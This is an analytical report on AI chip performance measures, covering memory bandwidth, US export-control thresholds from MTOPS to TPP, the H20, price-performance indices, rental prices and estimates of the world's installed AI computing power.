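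Peak speed also doesn't measure how fast chips can exchange data with each other. Google used 6,144 chips to train its language model PaLM, and chips in such a cluster must constantly exchange intermediate results. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighbouring chips over Nvidia's own links, about seven times the rate of the standard connection inside a computer. Gaming cards often offer more 32-bit speed per dollar than data-centre chips, but their weaker links make them much less suitable for large training runs.

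Because of these bottlenecks, utilisation depends on the job. Epoch AI cites a range of 5% to 20% for common supercomputing work, which is lower than is usual in AI training.

### Why inference often depends on memory bandwidth

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. When a chip serves a single user, it must read all of the model's active parameters from memory for each token, and it uses each parameter in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip performs about one operation per byte. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes and perform 990 trillion operations per second, so it must perform almost 300 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. With a single user, it runs at about a third of 1% of that speed.

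For example, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes. For each token, an H100 needs 18 milliseconds to read the parameters and 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, so it can write at most about 56 tokens per second. A chip with twice the peak speed and the same memory bandwidth would be no faster, while one with twice the bandwidth would write about 112 tokens per second.

Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so the chip can read each parameter once and use it for everyone's next token. With about 300 requests in a batch, an H100's arithmetic units would be as busy as its memory. In practice, the chip also has to store and reread intermediate results for all the text so far in each conversation, and different conversations can't share these. Long conversations therefore use up the memory and its bandwidth at much smaller batch sizes.

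Training is different because the whole text is available in advance, so the chip can apply each parameter to thousands of tokens at once. The same is true when a model reads a prompt. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth, rather than computation, often limits inference, and uses the total memory bandwidth of AI chips as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve models.

### Supercomputer limits in the 1990s

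Governments have nevertheless based export limits on peak speed for decades, mainly because it is easy to work out. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, explains in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) that a rating for export purposes has to be easy to calculate, be independent of software, be open to government audit, and give each computer a single number. A benchmark test would measure performance better, but the result would depend on the software and on who tuned it.

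From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how the export limits rose. In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence, and by 1994 the limit had risen to 1,500. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to the third tier, which included China, Russia and India, needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military, and above 7,000 for any buyer.

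Three increases announced between July 1999 and August 2000 raised the limit from 7,000 to 28,000. It rose to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 a year later. From 1996 to 2002 it grew 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months.

Officials raised the limits as the computers on the market got faster. The 2002 limit reportedly matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many of these desktops would have needed a licence under the 1996 rule. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the administration had based its increases on which computers were widely available, without working out which military uses it needed to prevent at each level of performance.

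The auditors also objected to the unit itself, because MTOPS depended on the processor's clock rate and ignored both memory access time and the connections between processors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, argued that no single parameter could measure a system's performance, because buyers could link ordinary machines into a cluster. It wanted to abolish the controls. Defenders of MTOPS replied that an imperfect common measure was better than none.

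### Weighted teraflops

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, in weighted teraflops:

> adjusted peak performance = Σ Wᵢ × Rᵢ

Rᵢ is the peak speed of processor i in trillions of operations per second, counting only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. The weight Wᵢ is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. Officials based the weights on the performance each kind achieved in practice, so they roughly correct for utilisation. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops.

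MTOPS had included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors were designed to perform quickly for video and sound. The Commerce Department said this overstated their capacity for scientific work by up to a factor of two. Under the new formula, a chip that can't handle 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it is. The formula made sense for simulating nuclear weapons but would have been useless for AI, which relies on short numbers.

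The department had considered measures that included memory or the connections between processors, but rejected them because they were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. Connections still affected the score because they determined which processors were counted. A computer with four 2.6-gigahertz processor cores from AMD scored 0.00624, and a cluster of such computers on an ordinary Ethernet network had the same score, however many computers it had. But if a manufacturer joined processors through its own specialised network, all of them counted, so a Cray XT3 with 1,024 AMD processors of the same speed scored 1.6, more than twice the limit.

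The rule therefore treated two machines with the same total arithmetic speed very differently. This was partly because the department, when it set the limit, took into account that China already had clusters of standard parts on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The department could still control special-order machines.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the United States moved the limit from whole computers to individual chips and began counting operations on short numbers again. A chip needed a licence for China if it had both a score of at least 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second times bit length, and a data transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic speed but transferred data at only 400 gigabytes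 per second, and later with the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, closed this gap. It dropped the transfer rate, kept the score of 4,800 under the name Total Processing Performance (TPP), and added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, performance density is meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one.

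| TPP | Performance density | Treatment of data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Fully restricted |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Fully restricted |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Exporter must notify the government first |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Exporter must notify the government first |

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19. If Nvidia split it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit of 4,800, but the density would still be 19 and the chips would remain restricted. To meet both limits, a manufacturer must use far more silicon than the chip's speed requires, which raises the cost of each unit of computing power. The rule does not limit memory.

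### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit these rules. It uses a piece of silicon as large as the H100's but has a 16-bit peak of only 148 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is 2,368 and its density about 2.9, so it falls just below even the lower tier. Because the 2023 rule no longer limited link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second. Its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, about a fifth more than the H100's.

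According to Epoch AI's price data, the H20 provided about a third as much TPP per dollar as the H100. Buyers still spent $1.75 billion on it in the first quarter of 2024 and $4.43 billion in the first quarter of 2025. The 2025 figure was about half of worldwide spending on the H100 and H200 in that quarter.

One explanation is that Chinese companies had no legal way to buy anything better from Nvidia. The timing fits, since sales began in the quarter after the 2023 rule took effect, and Nvidia made the chip for China. But these companies could also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres or buy Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has at least twice the H20's peak speed and, by most estimates, less than half its memory bandwidth. If only peak speed had mattered, they should have chosen the Huawei chip. However, Huawei could make only a limited number of chips and many developers depend on Nvidia's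 software, which weakens the evidence that buyers cared about more than peak speed.

The other explanation is that buyers wanted the H20's memory bandwidth for inference. Epoch AI's figures imply an H20 price of about $12,000, compared with $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. At those prices, a dollar bought about 2.5 times as much memory bandwidth in H20s as in H100s.

Running the 30-billion-parameter model for a single user, an H20 could write about 67 tokens per second and an H100 about 56. Once the H20 serves 37 users at a time, its arithmetic units are fully busy and its output levels off at about 2,500 tokens per second, while the H100's keeps rising to about 16,500. Allowing for price, the H20 generates text more cheaply up to a batch of about 95 users. This comparison ignores the stored results of each conversation, which take up bandwidth and so favour the H20 at larger batches too. For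 training, the H20's disadvantage remains about threefold.

Both explanations are probably right. The export rule explains why these companies did not buy H100s, and memory bandwidth explains much of why they would pay $12,000 for a chip that would be worth about $3,900 at the H100's price per unit of TPP. Nvidia may have been able to charge some of that premium because these customers had few alternatives. Its sales figures can't separate this effect from that of memory bandwidth, because it did not offer the chip to buyers who were free to choose an H100.

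US officials also came to see bandwidth as important. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. Spending on the H20 fell to $1.86 billion in the second quarter and $0.21 billion in the third.

Buyers spent a total of about $18.5 billion on H20s, enough for roughly 1.5 million chips at the implied price. These chips equal about 230,000 H100s by TPP, or about 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. The amount they add to an estimate of China's computing power could therefore differ about eightfold depending on the measure.

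### The rules in force at the end of 2026

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added export controls on high-bandwidth memory, which China needs to build competing AI chips. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set a limit on the memory bandwidth of finished AI chips.

Before that rule, officials presumed that they would deny any application for a licence to send a restricted chip to China. They now review applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit affects only this review. Under the general rule, TPP and performance density still determine whether a chip needs a licence.

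The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Specifications for both appear in Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 16-bit operations per byte at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 37 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 295 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 206 |
| MI325X | 20,800 | 6.0 | 217 |
| January 2026 limit | 21,000 | 6.5 | – |

The MI325X is within 1% of the TPP limit and within 8% of the bandwidth limit, so officials may well have set the limits to fit it. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains why the rule uses both measures. Higher TPP makes training faster and cheaper, while higher bandwidth lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently. The bandwidth limit also disqualifies an enlarged H20, with modest arithmetic speed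 and a lot of fast memory, from the easier review.

The Commerce Department has since addressed the objections to memory measures that it raised in 2006. It defined total memory bandwidth to include every connection between the chip and its memory, wherever the memory is located, unless the exporter has already counted it as a link to other chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the specifications before each shipment, usually from a sample. Applicants must also report memory capacity, link speed and power use, though the rule sets no limits on these.

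For each chip model, exports to China also may not exceed half of the TPP that the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that this could allow up to one million H200s. That many H200s would have more than four times the total TPP of all the H20s ever sold, but about a fifth less total memory bandwidth.

The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, applies TPP to whole data centres. It aims to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they can't import. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that restricted chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. About 760 H100s have that much TPP combined. Data centres that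 already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The 2006 formula ignored clusters on ordinary networks, but the new rule adds up separate data centres if their operator links them to share work. This makes it harder to avoid the limit by spreading chips over several sites. The total does not include memory bandwidth, so an operator that serves Chinese customers with H200s instead of H100s can stay under 12 million TPP with the same number of chips and offer those customers 43% more memory bandwidth.

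## Computing power per dollar

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for general inflation. Forecasters can't estimate how much computation a budget will buy from a chip's speed alone, because faster chips usually cost more. Published estimates of the doubling time of price-performance range from about a year and a half to more than four years. Over a decade, the speed a dollar buys would grow 16-fold with a doubling time of 2.5 years and about 59-fold with one of 1.7 years.

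### Why published doubling times differ

In an earlier study, Epoch AI collected prices and 32-bit speeds for 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work. It fitted an exponential trend to FLOP/s per dollar for the full set and for several subsets. Its newer estimate, published in 2026, covers chips bought from 2023 to 2025.

| Sample | Speed measure | Doubling time in years (interval) | Growth per year |
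|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 33% |
| 26 of these used in machine-learning research | 32-bit | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 40% |
| 57 with the best price-performance in their month | 32-bit | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 26% |
| 91 with a known 16-bit speed | 16-bit | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 35% |
| Purchases of 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | TPP | 1.7 (1.4–2.3) | 49% |

The intervals are 95% in the first four rows and 90% in the last.

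Epoch AI recommended 2.5 years, the figure for all 470 GPUs, as the more reliable one. It suspected that the 26 GPUs researchers used showed faster growth partly because laboratories spent more on better cards over time. One reason to prefer the 26 is that the 470 include many gaming cards that no AI company would buy in bulk, but the two rates are not statistically distinguishable.

Number formats have caused larger disagreements. A 2019 analysis by Bergal found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 4.4 years, 16-bit speed every 3.0 years, and 16-bit speed every 1.8 years when the chip multiplies and adds in one step. Epoch AI's own analysis found almost no difference between the 16-bit and 32-bit trends, and Epoch AI attributes Bergal's 1.8 years to a sample of only nine record-setting chips. Our World in Data's chart *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed,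 so it leaves out most of the gains from tensor cores and shorter formats, a limitation its notes mention in part.

Unlike the earlier estimates, the newest one covers only data-centre chips, measures them by TPP, weights them by spending, and spans three years instead of fifteen. The table is thin evidence that progress has sped up from 33% to 49% a year. The intervals for the first and last rows just touch, and the interval for the 26 research GPUs includes 1.7 years, the doubling time at 49% a year.

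A comparison of two Nvidia chips also suggests that the change of measure matters more than the change of period. Epoch AI puts the GB300's inflation-adjusted price at about 5.5 times that of the 2016 P100. The GB300 has about 200 times the TPP, so TPP per dollar rose about 37-fold in nine years, which is also 49% a year. Two chips from one company can't establish a trend, but this comparison gives no sign that TPP per dollar grew more slowly before 2023.

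### How Epoch AI's purchase index works

For each quarter, Epoch AI adds up the TPP of all the chips sold and divides it by all the money spent on them:

> performance per dollar = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

Performance per dollar is the inverse of a unit-value index, which divides spending by performance. A 49% yearly rise in performance per dollar equals a 33% yearly fall in the price of a unit of performance. Like any unit-value index, it also depends on which chips people buy, so it rises when buyers merely switch to chips with more TPP per dollar.

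The sales volumes are estimates from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which gives most of them a 90% interval of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Overestimating sales of every chip by 50% would not change the result, because units sold appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. Only errors in each chip's share of sales affect the result.

Errors in prices are more serious. Epoch AI gives almost every chip a single price for the whole period. It estimates these prices from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of large orders. The exception is the H100, whose price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Epoch AI also uses the H100's figures for the H200, because the sales data combine the two. For any other chip, the index misses discounts late in the chip's life and premiums during a shortage.

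The index also mixes two kinds of price. For Nvidia chips, it uses the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for those chips Epoch AI uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. These prices are accurate for Google and Amazon, but an outside buyer would probably pay more.

The index also leaves out memory and the links between chips, because TPP is a peak figure. It covers chips sold, which may wait months for a data centre to be ready. It includes only the price of the chip, not that of the server, networking or building.

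### Several growth rates from one table

Epoch AI publishes spending and performance per dollar for each group of chips in each quarter, with the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. In the first quarter of 2023, buyers spent $0.76 billion on A100s at 0.63, $1.83 billion on H100s at 0.80 and $1.19 billion on other chips at 1.28. Weighting each figure by spending gives an average of 0.92. The same calculation for all twelve quarters gives this series:

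| Average performance per dollar | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 2024 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| 2025 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2.27 | 2.32 |

The average grew 2.5-fold in the 2.75 years from the first quarter to the last, or 40% a year. Epoch AI's figure of 49% comes from fitting an exponential trend to all twelve quarters, and fitting one to the series above gives the same rate. The fitted line starts at 0.71, well below the actual 0.92, and ends at 2.14, so it triples over the same period.

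The comparison of endpoints depends heavily on the first quarter, when H100 sales had barely begun and other chips took almost a third of spending. Epoch AI's database covers only Nvidia and Google for 2023, so the high figure for these other chips must come from Google's. Starting one quarter later raises the endpoint rate from 40% to 48%, so 49% looks like the better summary of these three years, but growth was not steady. It was about 6% a year until mid-2024, then the average more than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2025 as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. In the last quarter the average grew by only 2.5%. Most of the growth therefore comes from one change of generation, and the interval of 36% to 66% can't show how often such changes will happen.

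The computing power per dollar of Nvidia's newest chip rose from 0.80 (the H100) to 2.33 (the GB300), or about 47% a year. The average purchase improved more slowly, at 40% a year, because Google's chips had lifted the average above the H100 at the start of the period. By the end of 2025 the newest chip and the average purchase were almost equal, because the older GB200s still on sale offset the cheaper Google and Amazon chips. Among only the Nvidia chips that the table lists by name, excluding the H20, the average grew 46% a year.

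For a buyer who kept ordering H100s, performance per dollar would have risen only from 0.80 to 1.00, or about 8% a year. Price cuts account for about 5 percentage points and general inflation for the rest, since a constant dollar price falls in real terms. For a forecaster who combines this index with growth in budgets that aren't adjusted for inflation, the matching rate is Epoch AI's trend without the inflation adjustment, which is 45% a year.

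A matched-model index, which compares each chip only with itself over time, gives an even lower figure, roughly 6% a year with spending weights. About half of that gain comes from inflation and the rest from the H100, because Epoch AI holds every other chip's price constant. Matched models failed in the same way on Intel's list prices. But Intel actually kept those prices constant, whereas Epoch AI assumed constant prices because it lacked data. The 6% is therefore weak evidence about the market.

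| Method | Growth in performance per dollar, a year |
|---|---|
| Matched models, weighted by spending | 6% |
| H100 alone | 8% |
| All purchases, first and last quarter | 40% |
| Nvidia's newest chip | 47% |
| All purchases, fitted trend | 49% |

### Gains that come from the mix and the number format

A unit-value index can rise because the mix of purchases changes, even if no chip gets cheaper. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, is an unusually clear example. Its performance per dollar was 0.32, so its sales pulled the average down until the licence requirement of April 2025 almost ended them. Between the first and third quarters of 2025, average performance per dollar rose by 42% for all purchases and by 30% with the H20 excluded. The export restriction accounts for the difference.

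The number format has a larger effect. Nvidia's specifications list the GB300 at about 15,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000, 3.8 times the H100's. Its 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times the H100's, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). Epoch AI's sales database converts chips into H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed. According to its documentation, the choice of format seldom matters because a chip's speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. The GB300 is an exception because its speed triples from 8 bits to 4, and by the end of 2025 it accounted for more than half of all spending.

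Rating the GB300 on its 8-bit speed, with everything else unchanged, lowers its performance per dollar from 2.33 to about 1.5, below the GB200's 1.76. The average's annual growth then falls from 40% to about 30% when calculated from the first and last values, and from 49% to about 40% when calculated from the fitted trend.

Whether to count the extra 4-bit speed depends on how the chips are used. Developers can serve many models with 4-bit numbers. But Epoch AI reports that the leading laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for training, so a company that buys GB300s for training gets much less of the improvement. Forecasts of training compute should therefore use the lower rates.

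### What a hedonic index with memory would need

A hedonic index would be an obvious improvement, since memory affects what a chip is worth. It would be estimated by regressing price on TPP, memory bandwidth and a time dummy. The current data are insufficient for this, because Epoch AI has prices for only 24 chips, nearly all with a single price over three years. Even with 81 prices, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first regression for processors did not establish whether prices had fallen or risen.

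Such an index would also need prices for chips that differ in bandwidth but not in speed. The best pair is the H100 and the H200, which have the same TPP, but the H200 has 43% more bandwidth. Their price difference would indicate what buyers pay for bandwidth (and for the H200's larger memory), but the sales data combine the two chips. The H20's price is a poor guide because its buyers couldn't legally choose an H100. Google's and Amazon's chips would need separate treatment, or the regression would attribute their missing profit margin to whatever characteristics they share.

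Counting memory bandwidth as part of a chip's quality would probably lower the growth rate, as a comparison of two chips illustrates. The GB300 has 3.8 times the H100's TPP and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth (about 8 terabytes per second), and its implied price of about $42,000 is 1.6 times the H100's. If buyers valued TPP and bandwidth equally, so that quality rose with the square root of each, the GB300 would offer about 1.85 times the H100's quality per dollar, compared with 2.33 times when only TPP counts. Growth for Nvidia's newest chip would then fall from 47% to about 36% a year. The equal weights are an assumption, but bandwidth has grown more slowly than TPP, so any positive weight on it lowers the rate as long as the two weights add up to one.

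Tests of what the chips deliver point the other way. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, from a firm that researches the chip industry, compares the cost of generating a million tokens at three levels of speed for each user:

| Operating point | GB300 | H200 | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.118 | $0.751 | 6.4 |
| Second | $0.286 | $2.877 | 10.1 |
| Third | $1.193 | $9.940 | 8.3 |

These costs imply about $2.65 an hour for a GB300 and $1.45 for an H200. The GB300 therefore has only about 2.1 times the H200's TPP per dollar, and its measured advantage is three to five times as large as that.

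Part of the explanation is that memory capacity can work as a threshold. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compared the two systems running a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Judging by the specifications, the GB300 would do at most 1.25 times as much per dollar as the GB200, but in tests it did up to 2.31 times as much. Its larger memory made it possible to divide the model among chips in a way that did not fit on the GB200. A regression in which value rises smoothly with each characteristic would miss a jump like this.

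Links between chips also matter. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies, this index gives the GB300 about 25 times the H100's capacity per chip for agentic work, in which a model carries out long, many-step tasks. It also gives a GB300 in a rack of 72 linked chips 1.9 times the capacity of a chip with the same type of silicon in a group of eight. About half of the GB300's capacity on this measure therefore depends on the rack, but Epoch AI's chip prices exclude the rack's cost.

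At the implied chip prices, 25 times the capacity would mean about 15 times as much capacity per dollar. That is too high as a general measure of progress since 2023, because it applies to long agentic tasks, which few customers were running when the H100 came out. These tasks fill up memory, so they favour the newer system, which has more of it. An index based on the short conversations of 2023 would show a smaller gain. When buyers' habits change, statisticians often calculate an index using both the old habits and the new ones and average the results, but nobody appears to have done this for AI chips.

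Benchmark scores and technical characteristics gave different results for Intel's processors too. For AI chips, though, the two kinds of measure suit different purposes. A forecast of training compute needs FLOP per dollar, corrected for utilisation. A forecast of how many AI agents a company can afford to run needs tokens per dollar on a stated task. The two measures are diverging quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

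### The seller's margin

Buyers don't always get more for their money from better technology, because the seller can raise the price. The H100 has 3.2 times the TPP of its predecessor, the A100, but in Epoch AI's table it offered only 27% more TPP per dollar in early 2023, which means it cost about 2.5 times as much. In *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis*, Patel and Nishball (2024) also judged the H100's improvement over the A100 poor once all costs are included, and blamed the steep rise in price.

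Nvidia's profit margin also explains part of the gap between its chips and its customers' own designs. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 in the last quarter of 2025, two and a half times the GB300's score, but Google gets it roughly at cost. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reported that Amazon's Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar in a test of agentic work, though responses started sooner on the GB300. Even when a test measures real performance, a chip's advantage per dollar can come partly from a price that does not yet include a seller's profit.

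To measure what a developer can buy, forecasters should include margins in the price, since developers pay them. But a fall in margins can happen only once, so forecasters should not project the resulting growth forward. If margin made up half of a chip's price, removing all of it would double performance per dollar, the same gain as about 1.7 years of growth at 49% a year.

The index may soon show the opposite effect, because Google has begun to sell its chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and Epoch AI plans to include the prices these customers pay. Once those prices are included, measured price-performance for the same chip will probably fall, even though the chip will be no worse and Google will pay no more for its own.

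### Buying and renting

Many developers rent chips instead of buying them, and rents have recently risen. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, so a dollar spent on this contract bought 28% less computation after five months. The purchase trend implies that rents should fall instead. If new chips offer 49% more computation per dollar each year, owners of old ones should have to cut their rents by about a third a year to compete.

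SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to a surge in demand. Chips for rent without a long contract had sold out, and customers who had them would not give them up. In such a shortage, a developer may be unable to get the newest chip at its usual price and has to bid for an old one. Epoch AI's index uses one price for each chip, so it doesn't reflect this. The higher rents have lasted. On 3 November 2026, the average rent on the marketplace Akash was $2.73 for an H100 and $1.49 for an A100. At those rates, an H100 provides about 1.7 times the A100's TPP per dollar, compared with 1.27 times at the purchase prices of early 2023.

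Rents and purchase prices are related because an owner must recover the chip's loss of value, interest, and the cost of electricity, the server and the building. At $2.73 an hour, continuous rental covers the price of a $26,000 chip in about 13 months, before any of the other costs. Profit depends mostly on how long the chip continues to earn rent. Purchase prices have also held up. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single H100s for sale at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026, although two newer generations were already on the market or close to it.

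Rents are hard to summarise in one number because the same chip costs very different amounts from different providers. Spheron found hourly rates for an H100 from $2.20 to $12.29. *Cloud GPU Rental Prices* (Laurent, 2026) lists hourly rates for a machine with eight H100s of $55.04 at Amazon ($6.88 per chip) and $88.49 at Google ($11.06 per chip). The largest providers' list prices include other services, and big customers negotiate discounts, so a simple average of advertised rates would be too high. It would also jump whenever a provider joined or left the sample. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted mean of quotes and surveyed contract prices that is meant to resist such jumps.

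Even the premium that customers pay for newer hardware changes within months. The investor Tunguz reports that the extra cost of renting a B200, a Blackwell chip, instead of an H200 had collapsed by November 2025 and later recovered. The B200 has more than twice the H200's TPP, so for a while customers paid much less for the additional speed. Tunguz links the recovery partly to new AI models that need more memory. A hedonic index built from rents in those months would have valued speed much lower in one quarter than a few quarters later.

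Rental prices are therefore the better guide to how much computing a developer without its own chips can do this year, while purchase prices are the better guide to how much computing power an industry that builds its own data centres can install over several years. A forecast that applied the 49% trend to a budget for rented chips would have been wrong about even the direction of change between October 2025 and March 2026.

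## Total installed computing power

Installed compute depends on how much buyers have spent on AI chips over the years and how much computing power each dollar bought. Nobody counts these chips directly, so Epoch AI estimates their number from chip companies' sales.

### Counting chips from revenue

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter but rarely discloses how many chips it sold. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, mainly using remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated average price. For the third quarter of 2025, it attributes about $23.3 billion to the B300 (the chip in GB300 systems) and divides by $43,000 per chip to get 541,000 chips. A B300 has 2.53 times the H100's 8-bit speed, so that quarter's B300s added 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

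There is less evidence for other makers. For Google, Epoch AI estimates what the company pays Broadcom, which supplies its chips, and divides that by a modelled price per chip. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates, which ranged from 200,000 to 450,000 chips for the Ascend 910B in 2024. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and those of smaller makers such as Cerebras.

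Epoch AI's revenue model can be checked against company disclosures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips, not counting China. The model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These differences partly cancel out, and the model's total in H100-equivalents is about 7% below the total from Huang's figures.

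The estimate for Amazon was less accurate. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips had been deployed by the end of 2025, partly by assuming that two large sites held about half of them. Amazon later disclosed a total of 1.4 million by early 2026. The central estimate of 2.5 million exceeds that by 1.1 million chips, or about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. This is less than 4% of the world total but a large error for anyone studying Amazon.

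### The total and its growth

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Its data covered Nvidia's sales only up to late October 2025. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total at roughly 20 million for the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It describes this as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to the capacity sold each quarter. The two rates are equal only when sales have grown at a steady rate for a long time, which they have not. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull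 before Nvidia's accounts include sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips.

Growth in the installed stock slows later than growth in additions. In 2025 the stock tripled, although additions were only 2.7 times those of 2024. For projections from 2026 onwards, 2.5-fold annual growth in additions seems a better starting point than 3.3-fold, because the higher figure includes the surge of 2023. Over three years, additions would grow 16-fold at the lower rate and 36-fold at the higher one.

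Part of the measured growth also comes from wider coverage. The data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and late that year for Google, but only in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. In Epoch AI's table, these last three companies account for about a quarter of the H100-equivalents sold in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI nevertheless puts their share of production in early 2024 at less than 10%, and therefore thinks the missing data hardly matter. Part of the higher share is an artefact, because Epoch AI seems to have spread Amazon's yearly total for Trainium2 evenly over 2024, although the chip became available only late in the year. Even if the three companies had held a quarter of the market all along, adding their missing sales would lower the growth rate only from 3.3 to about 3, well within the interval.

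### Spending and price-performance

In the quarterly data behind Epoch AI's price-performance index, spending on AI chips rose 15.9-fold in constant dollars, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so the computing power sold per quarter rose 40-fold. In natural logarithms, which turn the product of the two factors into a sum, spending contributed 2.77 and performance per dollar 0.93, so spending accounts for 75% of the total.

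This average hides a large change in the middle of the period:

| Period | Quarterly spending | Performance per dollar | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q2 2024 | × 7.1 | × 1.06 | 97% |
| Q2 2024 to Q4 2025 | × 2.2 | × 2.4 | 48% |
| Whole period | × 15.9 | × 2.5 | 75% |

At first, growth came almost entirely from buyers spending more on much the same chips. Later, the switch to Blackwell contributed about as much as the extra spending. Rating the GB300 by its 8-bit speed, as the H100-equivalent does, raises the share due to spending to 55% in the later period and 79% overall. Leaving Trainium2 and all the chips that Epoch AI groups as "other" out of the final quarter lowers the growth in spending to 13-fold, but spending still accounts for 74% of the total growth.

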